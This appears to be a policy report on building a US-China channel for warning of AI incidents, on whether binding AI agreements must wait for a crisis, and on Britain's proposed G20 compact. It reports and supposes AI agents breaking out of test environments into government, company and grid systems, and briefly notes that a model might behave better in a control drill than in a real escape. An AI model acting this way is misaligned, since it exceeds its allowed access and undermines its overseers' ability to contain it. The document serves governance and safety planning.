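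### Seven things the channel needs

The nuclear agreements contain examples of almost everything a channel for AI incident warnings would need. The American and Chinese governments have published very little that is comparable.

| What the channel needs | How Washington and Moscow did it | What Washington and Beijing have made public |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of a notifiable incident | Accidental, unauthorised or unexplained events with a possible nuclear detonation | No agreed definition |
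| A threshold | A risk of nuclear war | None; the American proposal spoke of "national security events" |
| Staffed contact points | Two centres that never closed | None named |
| Authentication | Coding tapes, which each side delivered through its embassy | Nothing |
| A time limit | "Immediately" for accidents; at least 24 hours before a missile test | No fixed limit; Bessent spoke of swift notification |
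| A rule on what follows an alert | The weapon's owner must try to make it harmless | Nothing |
| Exercises | Test messages every hour | Nothing |

The hardest part is defining which incidents call for a warning. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during OpenAI's internal training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of a government health statistics service in Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records, so a rule based on damage would not cover the event. But if the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have found an American company's software inside a government system, and would have wanted Washington to tell them first.

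A better definition would list observable events, as a good domestic threshold does: a frontier model's weights leave its developer's control, a developer cannot stop its AI agent, or an agent gets inside another country's essential services. States could then set a low threshold for sending a message and a much higher one for waking a president.

Authentication matters more than it did when the Moscow-Washington hotline was set up in 1963, because AI can now imitate a leader's voice. A forged alert could make a government shut down its own power stations, and a forged "all clear" could be worse. Text messages with codes exchanged beforehand are much safer than a phone call from a familiar voice.

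The time limit for warning a rival state has to suit the speed of AI systems. A 24-hour limit would leave time for four break-ins as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run against Zero Energy.

Finally, each government has to decide who will answer the other's warnings. In both countries the people who understand frontier models often lack the authority to act, a problem the Asia Society Center for China Analysis calls the "expertise-authority gap". Bessent has the president's trust, but his department has few staff for this work and little experience with AI. China's foreign and commerce ministries can conduct talks, but they cannot direct the regulators, police and armed forces that would have to respond. The desk at each end therefore needs phone numbers for an expert who can interpret the alert and an official who can act on it.

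### When a company knows first

A government guards and counts its nuclear weapons, but it depends on developers to tell it when an AI model has escaped. If a developer takes a week to notice the escape, the government's warning to a rival state will arrive a week late, even over the best hotline.

Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable, an escaped AI agent may look like an ordinary hacker for days. Nuclear accidents are also rare, but software malfunctions constantly, so a channel with a loose definition of an incident could fill up with trivial reports. When a criminal misuses a model that anyone can download, there may be no responsible government to send the alert.

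OpenAI has called for secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators worldwide to share warnings, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Direct contact between companies would be faster, because an American developer could tell a Chinese power company which computer to disconnect. But it would also put a private firm in the middle of a dispute between two nuclear powers, possibly before its own government knew. A sensible compromise would let companies exchange technical details about an attack immediately but require them to phone their own government at the same time. Governments would then use their own channel to give assurances that companies cannot, about what the state itself did and intends to do.

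### One alert, step by step

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased agent. An engineer notices that the agent has left the test network and logged in to two computers at a company that runs Chinese electricity substations. Nobody has lost power. With a working channel, events might go like this:

1. **Hour 0:** The developer cuts off the agent's access and phones the American duty desk.
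2. **Hour 1:** The duty officer checks the agreed list. An agent has entered another country's essential services, so the event is notifiable. The officer needs no proof of damage and no minister's permission.
3. **Hour 2:** The desk sends a coded text message. It gives the time of the intrusion, the addresses of the two computers, what the agent seemed to be trying to do, what the developer has done, what nobody knows yet and when the next message will come. It does not describe the model's design.
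4. **Hour 2½:** The desk in Beijing checks the code and confirms receipt, which commits China to nothing. It passes the message to the electricity company, the cyber regulator and the military's duty officers, so that none of them mistakes the intrusion for the start of an attack.
5. **Hour 5:** Chinese engineers find the agent's traces on both computers, at the times given. They also find traces on a third computer, and Beijing asks about it.
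6. **Hour 8:** The developer searches its logs again, discovers that it had missed the third computer and finds a fourth. Washington sends both addresses.
7. **Day 3:** Both sides agree that the incident is over and set a date to review it.

The admission of error in the hour-8 message may embarrass the developer but should help to persuade Beijing. An American spy agency could plant software in China's grid and call it an accident. But an agency that handed over a full list of infected computers would lose access to them, so the list is better evidence of good faith than any assurance. The agency might still leave a fifth computer off the list, so Chinese engineers would have to search the rest of the network.

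Without the channel, the same engineers might find the agent on their own a few days later and, with no innocent explanation to check, misread it as hostile. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned of such a misreading in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and blamed the lack of shared criteria for alerts.

### Reasons to stay silent

A government in this position has reasons not to send the message. An alert reveals to a rival that an American laboratory cannot contain its own models. It may also reveal secrets, such as what an unreleased model can do or how the government detected the problem. And it looks like an admission of fault, which the rival could use to demand compensation or justify retaliation. The country that suffers an incident can be just as reluctant to report it, because a warning about an attack on its grid also reveals that the grid is easy to enter.

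Competition between the two countries strengthens these fears. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that joint action is very difficult because both have also proclaimed AI's value in global competition. In the interview where he described the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Days earlier, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese official might reasonably worry that Washington would use any admission of an incident to justify further restrictions.

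Suppose admitting an AI incident does a government 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while being caught hiding it does 100. Staying silent then does less expected harm only if the chance of discovery is below 10%. If both sides agree on terms that halve the harm of admitting an incident, that threshold falls to 5%. The real harms are unknown, and an official whose career is at risk may weigh them differently from the country as a whole. But governments can reduce the harm of admitting an incident in several ways.

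The most useful measure is a no-fault rule, under which an alert does not count as an admission of responsibility. There is a precedent in aviation, where American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The rule would be weaker between states because no higher authority could enforce it, and it could not stop a victim from suing the developer.

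Rival governments could protect their secrets by agreeing in advance on a fixed form for the first alert, limited to times, addresses and the steps already taken. Officials would then not have to decide during an incident what is safe to reveal, and leaving out a model's design would not look evasive. Each government could also promise to keep the other's alerts confidential for a set period. Either could easily break that promise, but the other might then stop sending alerts.

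### Practising before the first crisis

Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before they face an AI crisis (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Such habits are usually called confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification or a joint exercise that reduce the chance of misunderstanding between rival states. They don't require the two sides to trust each other at the start.

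The easiest measure is a regular test message, like the hourly ones on the Moscow link. It would show that the equipment works and that someone is monitoring it, and an unanswered test would reveal a problem when there is no crisis. The two desks could also write a short glossary to settle whether "AI" and "super intelligence" mean the same thing, and whether an "incident" includes a near miss.

Joint exercises would go further by letting officials work through the substation case together, with each side playing itself, and find out how long a message takes to get from the desk to someone who can act. Officials could also swap roles. An American playing a Chinese official would have to decide whether to believe Washington's account, and would quickly learn what an alert needs to contain.

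States could notify each other before risky AI tests, as they do before some missile launches. Agents with live internet access have already strayed into outside systems during tests in Britain and the United States. A government could tell its rival when such a test will run and which internet addresses the agent will use, so that the rival's engineers could recognise the agent if it entered their network. Companies might object because the notice would reveal something about a laboratory's schedule.

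Exchanging test methods is on the American agenda but more delicate. Chinese researchers have argued that they can't judge a model's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, suggests starting by exchanging limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. The two sides could compare how they test for a danger without showing each other the models or the results.

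The United States and China also have to choose a subject to start with. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis thinks the misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons may be the easiest, because neither government wants AI to help terrorists build them and both already list the danger in official documents. Cyberattacks are a much more sensitive subject, since American officials accuse China of hacking American infrastructure and stealing from American companies. But nearly all the incidents of 2026 involved AI agents breaking into computers, and a false accusation is most likely in such cases. Talks on weapons could build some trust, but the channel should cover cyber incidents from the start.

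Scientists can keep some contact going when officials stop talking. Prominent Chinese researchers, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, have signed joint statements with Western colleagues on "red lines" that AI should not cross. These Chinese researchers could also help an official in Beijing understand an alert.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. At that meeting, they could name the two duty desks and order a weekly test message, leaving the longer argument over definitions to their staff.

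## Does international agreement have to wait for a crisis?

International agreement does not always have to wait for a crisis. States have agreed to warn one another of dangers, and have given up weapons they had little use for, without a disaster prompting them. Rules that require the leading powers to give up something they value are rarer and have often followed a shock. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude in a March 2026 paper for Chatham House that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after an AI crisis, and that governments should prepare for that moment now. Most of the preparations they recommend would be worthwhile even if they are wrong about the crisis.

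### Why a crisis might have to come first

Their argument has four steps:

1. The main players want different things. The United States can regulate its AI companies at home if it wants to, so it has no reason to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept outside inspectors examining its models' weights and training. Most other countries care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it.
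2. Better summits cannot mend this. International efforts so far have mostly produced transparency, classifications of risk and voluntary restraint. The bodies behind them have little power to enforce anything, and governments increasingly disagree about basic facts.
3. Past regimes followed disasters. A crisis shows leaders what inaction costs, shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would normally block them. The opening soon closes, as attention moves on and old interests recover.
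4. States should therefore prepare now, so that they can use the opening well if it comes.

The claim about interests is most convincing for limits on building AI. If the United States slows its laboratories and China does not, the United States falls behind. China faces the same risk, so each waits for the other. A warning, however, can help the country that gives it even if the other country never gives one in return. If the United States tells China that an American AI agent has got into a Chinese network, it lowers the risk of Chinese retaliation.

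The two countries' views of the danger have also moved closer. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that recognition of the most extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". It cited tests by the Shanghai AI Laboratory that, according to one of Anthropic's founders, produced results similar to Anthropic's.

Chesterman and Hall (2026), two academics who served on a UN advisory body on AI, think the paper has misidentified the main conflict. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, they see AI as mainly a problem between governments and companies, since every state faces a technology that private firms control. They want willing countries to start building an international agency without waiting for the United States and China. Work such as comparing tests could then go ahead despite the deadlock. The agency would be much less able to deal with an escaped model, because the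 laboratories and most of the computing power would be in countries that had not joined. Chesterman and Hall accept that both powers will be indispensable in the long run.

### Four disasters and what they produced

Wilkinson and colleagues study three crises closely and refer more briefly to Chernobyl. In each case, something already existed that governments could build on.

| Disaster | What existed before | What governments built afterwards |
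|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | A UN-linked nuclear agency with the Soviet Union as a member; voluntary reporting guidelines | Two binding conventions within five months; a convention on reactor safety in 1994 |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, the Basel Committee on bank rules, the Financial Stability Forum | The Financial Stability Board in 2009; the Basel III bank rules from 2010 |
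| WannaCry, 2017 | Britain's new cyber centre; voluntary UN norms | Stronger national arrangements; no treaty |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | The World Health Organization (WHO) and binding health regulations | Revised regulations in 2024; a Pandemic Agreement in 2025 |

Chernobyl is the best case for the theory that international agreement has to wait for a crisis. When the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. That summer, government experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna drafted two conventions in less than four weeks, and states adopted them on 26 September. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to immediately tell other states about any accident that might affect them, including what happened, when and where. The experts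 could work so fast because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject the year before.

However, the notification convention requires very little. It sets no safety standard for reactors and gives nobody the right to inspect one. In the five months after Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident in history, governments agreed only on a duty to warn neighbouring countries and an arrangement for helping each other. Five months is also slow for AI. The length of cyber tasks that models can complete has been doubling in less time than that, so even rules agreed that quickly would be written for models that had already been overtaken.

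The financial crisis produced more agreement. Asset values fell by more than $2 trillion, and the major economies all faced failing banks and frozen credit, so each had a reason to cooperate. In April 2009 the G20 countries turned the Financial Stability Forum, created in 1999, into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. AI planners could copy one part of the new rules. Regulators score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital.

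These reforms also had limits. The board cannot force a country to follow its standards, and several major economies had still not put the last parts of Basel III into force in 2025. Chatham House adds that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them. The forum was created after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, so the institutions that made a good response possible in 2008 came partly from an earlier, smaller shock.

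WannaCry gives the theory much less support. In May 2017, this malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to release them. It affected more than a third of the trusts that run English hospitals and other health services, and cost the National Health Service £92 million. A lone security researcher stopped it by registering an internet address. After the attack, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had opened the previous October, gained more authority, and the government centralised its response to cyber crises.

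WannaCry changed little internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with clarifying that states should leave hospitals and other critical infrastructure alone, but a UN group had already agreed on a similar voluntary norm in 2015. That group's successor broke up without agreement in June 2017, a month after the attack. Even an attack on this scale evidently did not resolve governments' disagreements about cyber operations.

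The paper uses COVID-19 as a warning. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of the true toll range from 19 to 36 million. Yet governments mostly improvised on their own, competed for vaccines and blamed each other. The Pandemic Agreement took more than three years to negotiate, and the United States stayed out. Wilkinson and colleagues find that its guidance on sharing vaccines and paying for preparedness is missing or non-binding.

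They partly attribute the failure to WHO's weakness, but this explanation is incomplete. WHO had binding regulations, which it had strengthened after the 2003 SARS outbreak, and the IAEA could not enforce reactor safety in 1986 either. The dispute over the virus's origin may have mattered more. Nobody could seriously dispute where Chernobyl's fallout came from, whereas the argument over whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory in Wuhan turned a shared problem into an accusation.

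Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the success of 2008 to four conditions that held at once: the harm was similar across the major powers, institutions already existed, people understood the cause, and someone had the authority to act. An AI crisis might well lack one of them. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met, all four would be met only about 6% of the time. Preparation can make it more likely that the institutions and authority are in place, but it can do little to make the harm similar across the major powers.

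### Agreements that came without a disaster

Every case in the paper starts with a disaster, so the cases cannot show that a disaster is necessary for international agreement. Testing that requires looking at agreements that states reached without a disaster.

In 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union and others agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, although no such weapon had ever been used. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before armies used them widely. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that September. But the convention lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, and that exemption covers most of the matters that would arise in an AI crisis.

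The states that signed these agreements gave up little. Neither superpower needed weapons in orbit when it had missiles on the ground, and few generals planned to rely on blinding lasers. Frontier AI is harder to give up because governments expect it to determine which countries are richest and strongest.

The ozone agreements show how international agreement can become easier. Countries signed a convention to protect the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before scientists published their discovery of a hole in it over Antarctica, but the convention did not limit the chemicals responsible. The Montreal Protocol set limits in 1987, helped by public alarm about the hole and by the largest manufacturer beginning to see a profit in substitutes. For AI, the nearest equivalent to those substitutes would be safety techniques that barely slow developers down, and a way to check a laboratory's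 promises without seeing its secrets.

A disaster doesn't guarantee a binding international agreement. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. The much milder accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced no treaty, but it led American nuclear companies to set up a body to inspect one another's plants. After Chernobyl, the industry copied this model worldwide. Lessons from a small accident can therefore give governments or companies a design to adopt after a larger one.

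### What the autumn of 2026 proves

In September 2026, six months after Wilkinson and colleagues published their paper, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. No AI catastrophe had taken place, and a strict reading of the theory implies that they would not have agreed without one.

It did follow several scares. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* described the arrival of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking skills, as apparently a "gamechanger" for an American administration that had resisted regulation. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, notes that this intrusion involved no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. That made it easier for Washington to see AI incidents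 as its own problem and not only as a threat from China.

The nearest miss between the two countries became public on 18 September, two days before American officials proposed the channel. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN reported that the US military had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier in 2026 because a flawed intelligence report, prepared with the help of AI, indicated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and realised that it was baseless, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

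The timing is weak evidence for Huxiu's inference that the near miss led to the channel. Neither government has linked the two, China had announced an AI dialogue in May, and officials do not usually prepare a proposal like this in two days. The report may have made the proposal easier to accept, or its release in the same week may have been a coincidence.

The channel is also a very small agreement. ABC News reported that the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, and the channel appeared alongside items on tariffs, coal and fentanyl. It has no published rules and places no limits on anyone's AI. Even opponents of limits can accept it. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports setting up crisis channels because they would not constrain American developers.

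Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas, and their prediction concerns binding, enforceable rules, so the events of autumn 2026 do not refute it. Those events do count against the gloomier reading of their paper, in which the powers' interests are so opposed that diplomats can only wait. Near misses and demonstrations of what a model can do seem to be enough for a small step, much as the Cuban missile crisis was enough for the 1963 hotline.

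The theory would be seriously weakened if the two countries accepted a duty to report as clear as the one in the 1986 convention, or let outsiders check a limit on their laboratories, without a disaster first. If the channel still has no staff or definitions at the end of 2027, that would be evidence for the theory.

Even a working channel might not last. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend learning from the talks that the US and Chinese armed forces hold about encounters at sea under a 1998 agreement. They conclude that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both. But China cancelled the talks about encounters at sea in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

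### What to have ready

Wilkinson and colleagues first want governments to have an "off-the-shelf" treaty text ready. Diplomats would agree in advance on the main duties, the wording and how to handle countries that break them, then keep the draft until politics allows governments to adopt it. Their example is a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators that warm the climate. The United States had a draft ready years before countries adopted it at Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. No disaster caused that agreement, so the paper's best example of a ready-made text also shows that countries can agree without a crisis.

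An agreement drafted in advance should come in parts, because nobody knows which crisis will come. A short core might oblige governments to share information and help each other, with separate annexes on financial markets, biological weapons and escaped models. If trading software froze the markets, governments could adopt the core and the financial annex within weeks and leave the rest for later. Some bodies would not need a treaty. Chatham House suggests, for example, that the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

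The next part of this plan is "red lines", meaning risks or uses of AI that states agree in advance to treat as unacceptable. Crossing one would set off a fixed response, such as an immediate report if someone used AI to design a biological weapon. Governments could agree on a single red line without settling their wider disagreements. But a red line, like any other threshold, is only useful if people can see when someone has crossed it, which they couldn't do with "no loss of control".

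The institutes that test AI would need formal crisis roles. Wilkinson and colleagues also want the existing network of institutes to host rapid-response teams, like those that WHO sends to disease outbreaks. They would start with allies, who already trust one another with secrets. Starting there is realistic and probably the quickest way to get a working team, but it leaves out China, where outside help would be hardest to arrange during a crisis. Countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and Qatar could help bridge that gap by offering a neutral place to meet.

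Governments also need technical means of stopping a system. A "circuit breaker" interrupts a model when its output meets a set condition, such as solving the main obstacle to making a weapon. A "kill switch" shuts down or pauses the whole system. Companies would have to build both before a crisis, and neither would do much to stop stolen copies that the thief had altered. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend investing in chips that report their location and how they are being used, which could one day let rivals check each other's promises without entering each other's laboratories.

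Experts and diplomats need private channels to their counterparts abroad. The paper also recommends that governments practise working together to investigate an incident and announce its cause. Joint investigation may be the most valuable of these measures, given how much damage the dispute over COVID-19's origins did.

### What a crisis could get wrong

The most serious objection to waiting for a crisis is that people might not be able to recover from the first real one. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake and then let people switch it off. Any disaster that people survived would probably involve a much weaker AI, so they might conclude that the problem lay with that kind of system, fix it and carry on. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers possible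 pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that no event will produce an adequate response in time.

The danger of waiting for a crisis depends on the threat. Cyberattacks and market failures will probably vary in size, so governments would have several chances to learn. A sudden and complete loss of control over AI might give them no such chance, and preparing treaties to sign afterwards would be pointless. Wilkinson and colleagues don't recommend waiting, and they describe their approach as "explicitly second-best". But a minister could easily take the paper as permission to put off the hard negotiations, and that delay would help make the prediction that nothing will happen before a crisis come true.

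Governments could also draw the wrong lesson from a crisis by misreading its cause. Even the near miss over the Chinese ship has two explanations. Huxiu blames the AI for inventing the claim, while The Straits Times' summary says an analyst mistakenly identified the cargo. A government that blamed the AI would improve its tests of models, while one that blamed the analyst would improve its supervision of analysts, and choosing the wrong explanation would leave the real weakness in place. If the boarding had gone ahead and people had died, each country would also have had a strong reason to prefer the explanation that suited it.

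Waiting for a crisis can also produce bad rules. Six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, the United States passed the Patriot Act, which the government later used to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the act did not authorise this. Frightened legislators rarely read a long bill closely, and an AI disaster could lead to a similar law on surveillance or on who may own powerful computers.

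R Street Institute worries especially about binding limits, and cites two precedents that also began with talks. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the great powers' battleships, when the limits no longer suited it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. These cases are good reasons to distrust a limit that nobody can check, but weaker reasons to reject every limit, since the Soviet programme went undetected partly because the convention provided for no inspections.

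Drafting an agreement before a crisis gives the drafters time to think about cheating, but it also gives them a great deal of influence. In an emergency, leaders may adopt whatever draft is available, which an AI company or a single powerful government could have written. Countries that would be subject to the rules could reduce this danger by publishing competing drafts now, while lawyers and engineers have time to find the faults.

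## What could an international agreement in 2027 settle, and in which forum?

By the end of 2027, the leading economies could probably agree on which AI incidents to report, whom to tell and how to test frontier models. They are much less likely to agree on limits to AI development, or to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories. Britain wants to reach its agreement, the Manchester Compact, in the G20, a group of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The G20 could settle the wording, but other bodies would have to do most of the work.

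### What Burnham proposed

Burnham was already offering Britain as an honest broker for a global AI deal in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave the deal a name and four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office published the same day. In plain words, they are:

1. **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
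2. **Openness:** developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent checks:** outside experts can find out whether developers are managing those risks.
4. **Benefit:** developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign the compact at their Manchester summit. *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives the dates as 27 and 28 November 2027. He has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act, The Straits Times reported. As a first step, the AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026. Downing Street did not say what the standards would cover.

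The plan is to settle technical standards first and build a "coalition of the willing" around them, according to the Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report. The model is Gordon Brown's use of Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Every major economy was already losing money then, which gave Brown an advantage that Burnham lacks.

### How governments and companies have responded

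President Trump had rejected the idea before Burnham named it. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). On regulating advanced AI, he said he would "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main safeguard (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's position with that of Xi Jinping, who wants AI to stay under human control. Xi's words are close to Burnham's first guardrail, but agreeing with the principle commits China to very little.

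The administration's actions have been more flexible than the president's posts. In September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That request probably explains why Anthropic withheld a model from the institute. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the president's advisers also disagree about AI strategy, so Britain may find some allies in Washington.

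The companies are more receptive, at least to principles. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that works on British-American relations, drafted the principles after the King's meeting with AI developers in Scotland. They commit the signatories to a "human-centred approach" to AI. They could give Burnham some wording the companies have already accepted, but all five companies are American.

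The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind want a different sort of agreement. At the G7 summit in France in June, they called for a coalition led by the United States to set rules and standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted it to cover access to frontier models and trade in chips, and to exclude China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Canada supported the coalition, as The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported. Allies could share secrets more easily if China were excluded. But they would have no agreed way to deal with a dangerous Chinese model, and many of the strongest models that anyone can download are Chinese.

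Burnham's critics at home question his grasp of the subject and his timetable. He has admitted he needed persuading to appoint a separate AI minister, and Enikos describes scornful WhatsApp messages from colleagues who know more about technology. Barker thinks, based on Burnham's first four months in office, that his timeline could shift dramatically.

### What the G20 has already agreed

Britain starts from principles that G20 ministers agreed at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026. G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, to rely on existing regulators where possible, and to cooperate voluntarily. The American hosts went into the meeting asking members not to create any new institutions for governing AI (The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

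TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) describes the result as a diplomatic win for Trump, with all members backing rules on demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones. But the principles leave Britain more room than this account suggests. They support international standards based on results, and they allow new regulation for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address, which would surely include a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. In the accompanying G20 statement, ministers also encouraged members to advance "measurement science for AI", which is what the testing institutes do.

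Other parts of that statement will be harder to reconcile with the compact. Ministers affirmed that consumers would decide through free competition which models best met their needs. That works for choosing a chatbot, but it does not protect a hospital whose network an AI agent breaks into, because the hospital may never have been the developer's customer.

### Turning four guardrails into clauses

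A government cannot comply with a guardrail until negotiators decide whom it binds, what to measure, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. The table gives one possible version of each, with the hardest clause in bold.

| Guardrail | Who is bound | What is measured | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Developers of frontier models | **Whether the developer can find and stop every copy within an hour** | A state institute, in unannounced drills | The developer limits the model's use until it passes |
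| Openness | Developers, and the governments that receive their reports | Hours between discovering a listed event and reporting it | **A national desk that shares reports with other countries** | A fine under national law |
| Independent checks | Developers | Whether evaluators saw the model, its logs and its failed tests before release | **Evaluators whom the developer did not choose** | The evaluators publish the refusal, and governments stop buying the model |
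| Benefit | **Developers, cloud companies and states** | Protection against theft, and checks on who rents large amounts of computing | National cyber agencies | Closed accounts, and prosecution of the people responsible |

Nobody can yet measure whether a powerful AI system does what we want, so a clause requiring proof of good behaviour would either ban the most capable systems or have no effect. Negotiators could instead require developers to show, in a timed drill, that they can intervene when a system misbehaves. The test is crude, and a model might behave better in a drill than in a real escape, but a developer that fails it clearly cannot intervene fast enough.

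On openness, it is easier to list the events that developers must report than to decide who should see the reports, because sharing everything with the public and rival governments would be unsafe. The agreement could require a short notice to other governments within 24 hours and a public summary once the danger has passed. Countries would still argue about whether every G20 member, including Russia, should get the notice.

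The argument over independent checks is about the evaluators' nationality. The White House objected in September to a close ally testing American models first, and China would be unlikely to let a British team into one of its laboratories. Each country could appoint its own evaluators if they all used the same method and could publish without the developer's permission. But a government that wanted to protect a favoured domestic developer could appoint lenient evaluators.

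The last guardrail, which concerns "bad actors", is the least suitable for a legal text. Criminals will not be parties to the agreement, and a developer cannot cut off someone who has downloaded its model. The term could also include the hacking units of G20 members, which no leader will agree to give up in Manchester. Duties to protect models from theft and to identify large cloud customers would be useful. The hope that AI will serve science and medicine belongs in the preamble, since nobody could say what would breach it.

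### What a year is long enough for

A year is enough for a political agreement on definitions, contacts and methods, because officials can adapt work that already exists. A useful clause might read: "A state that learns that a developer in its territory has lost control of a copy of a frontier model will tell the other signatories within 24 hours." It needs no new institution and reveals no trade secret. A realistic timetable might be:

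1. **December 2026, Miami:** officials discuss the British standards, and each country agrees to name a contact.
2. **By April 2027:** the contacts exchange test messages and settle a list of reportable events.
3. **June 2027, Geneva:** institutes and companies run a joint exercise around the next AI summit, and officials correct the list.
4. **November 2027, Manchester:** leaders sign a short text, and the institutes keep the technical annex up to date.

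AI changes so quickly that a limit officials wrote in April could be out of date by the time leaders signed it. If the institutes can revise the annex, leaders won't have to renegotiate the whole text each time a limit needs updating.

A year is not enough for a treaty that limits how powerful a model may be, gives foreigners a right of inspection or sets international penalties. Such a treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, and the president does not want it. Countries also have no agreed way to measure or cap recursive self-improvement. They could start studying these questions in 2027 and prepare a draft in case a crisis creates political support for a treaty.

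### Six places to make a deal

Several forums are already competing for the subject, and each leaves out somebody who matters.

| Forum | Members | Speed | Technical skill | Power to bind | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | One leaders' summit a year | Little of its own | None | Taiwan, Singapore and most small states |
| AI summits | Varies; 87 or more countries in New Delhi, plus companies | About one a year | Borrowed from scientists and companies | None | A permanent staff to follow up promises |
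| Network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Fast, once members agree on a task | The highest | None | China, India and most poorer countries |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members; 40 scientists on the panel | Yearly reports and meetings | High on the panel | None | American support; military AI |
| China's proposed cooperation body | Open in principle to any state | Depends on who joins | Unproven | Depends on its charter | Probably the United States and its closest allies |
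| Deals between two states | Usually the United States and China | Days or decades | Whatever each side brings | Strong if they ratify a treaty | Everyone else |

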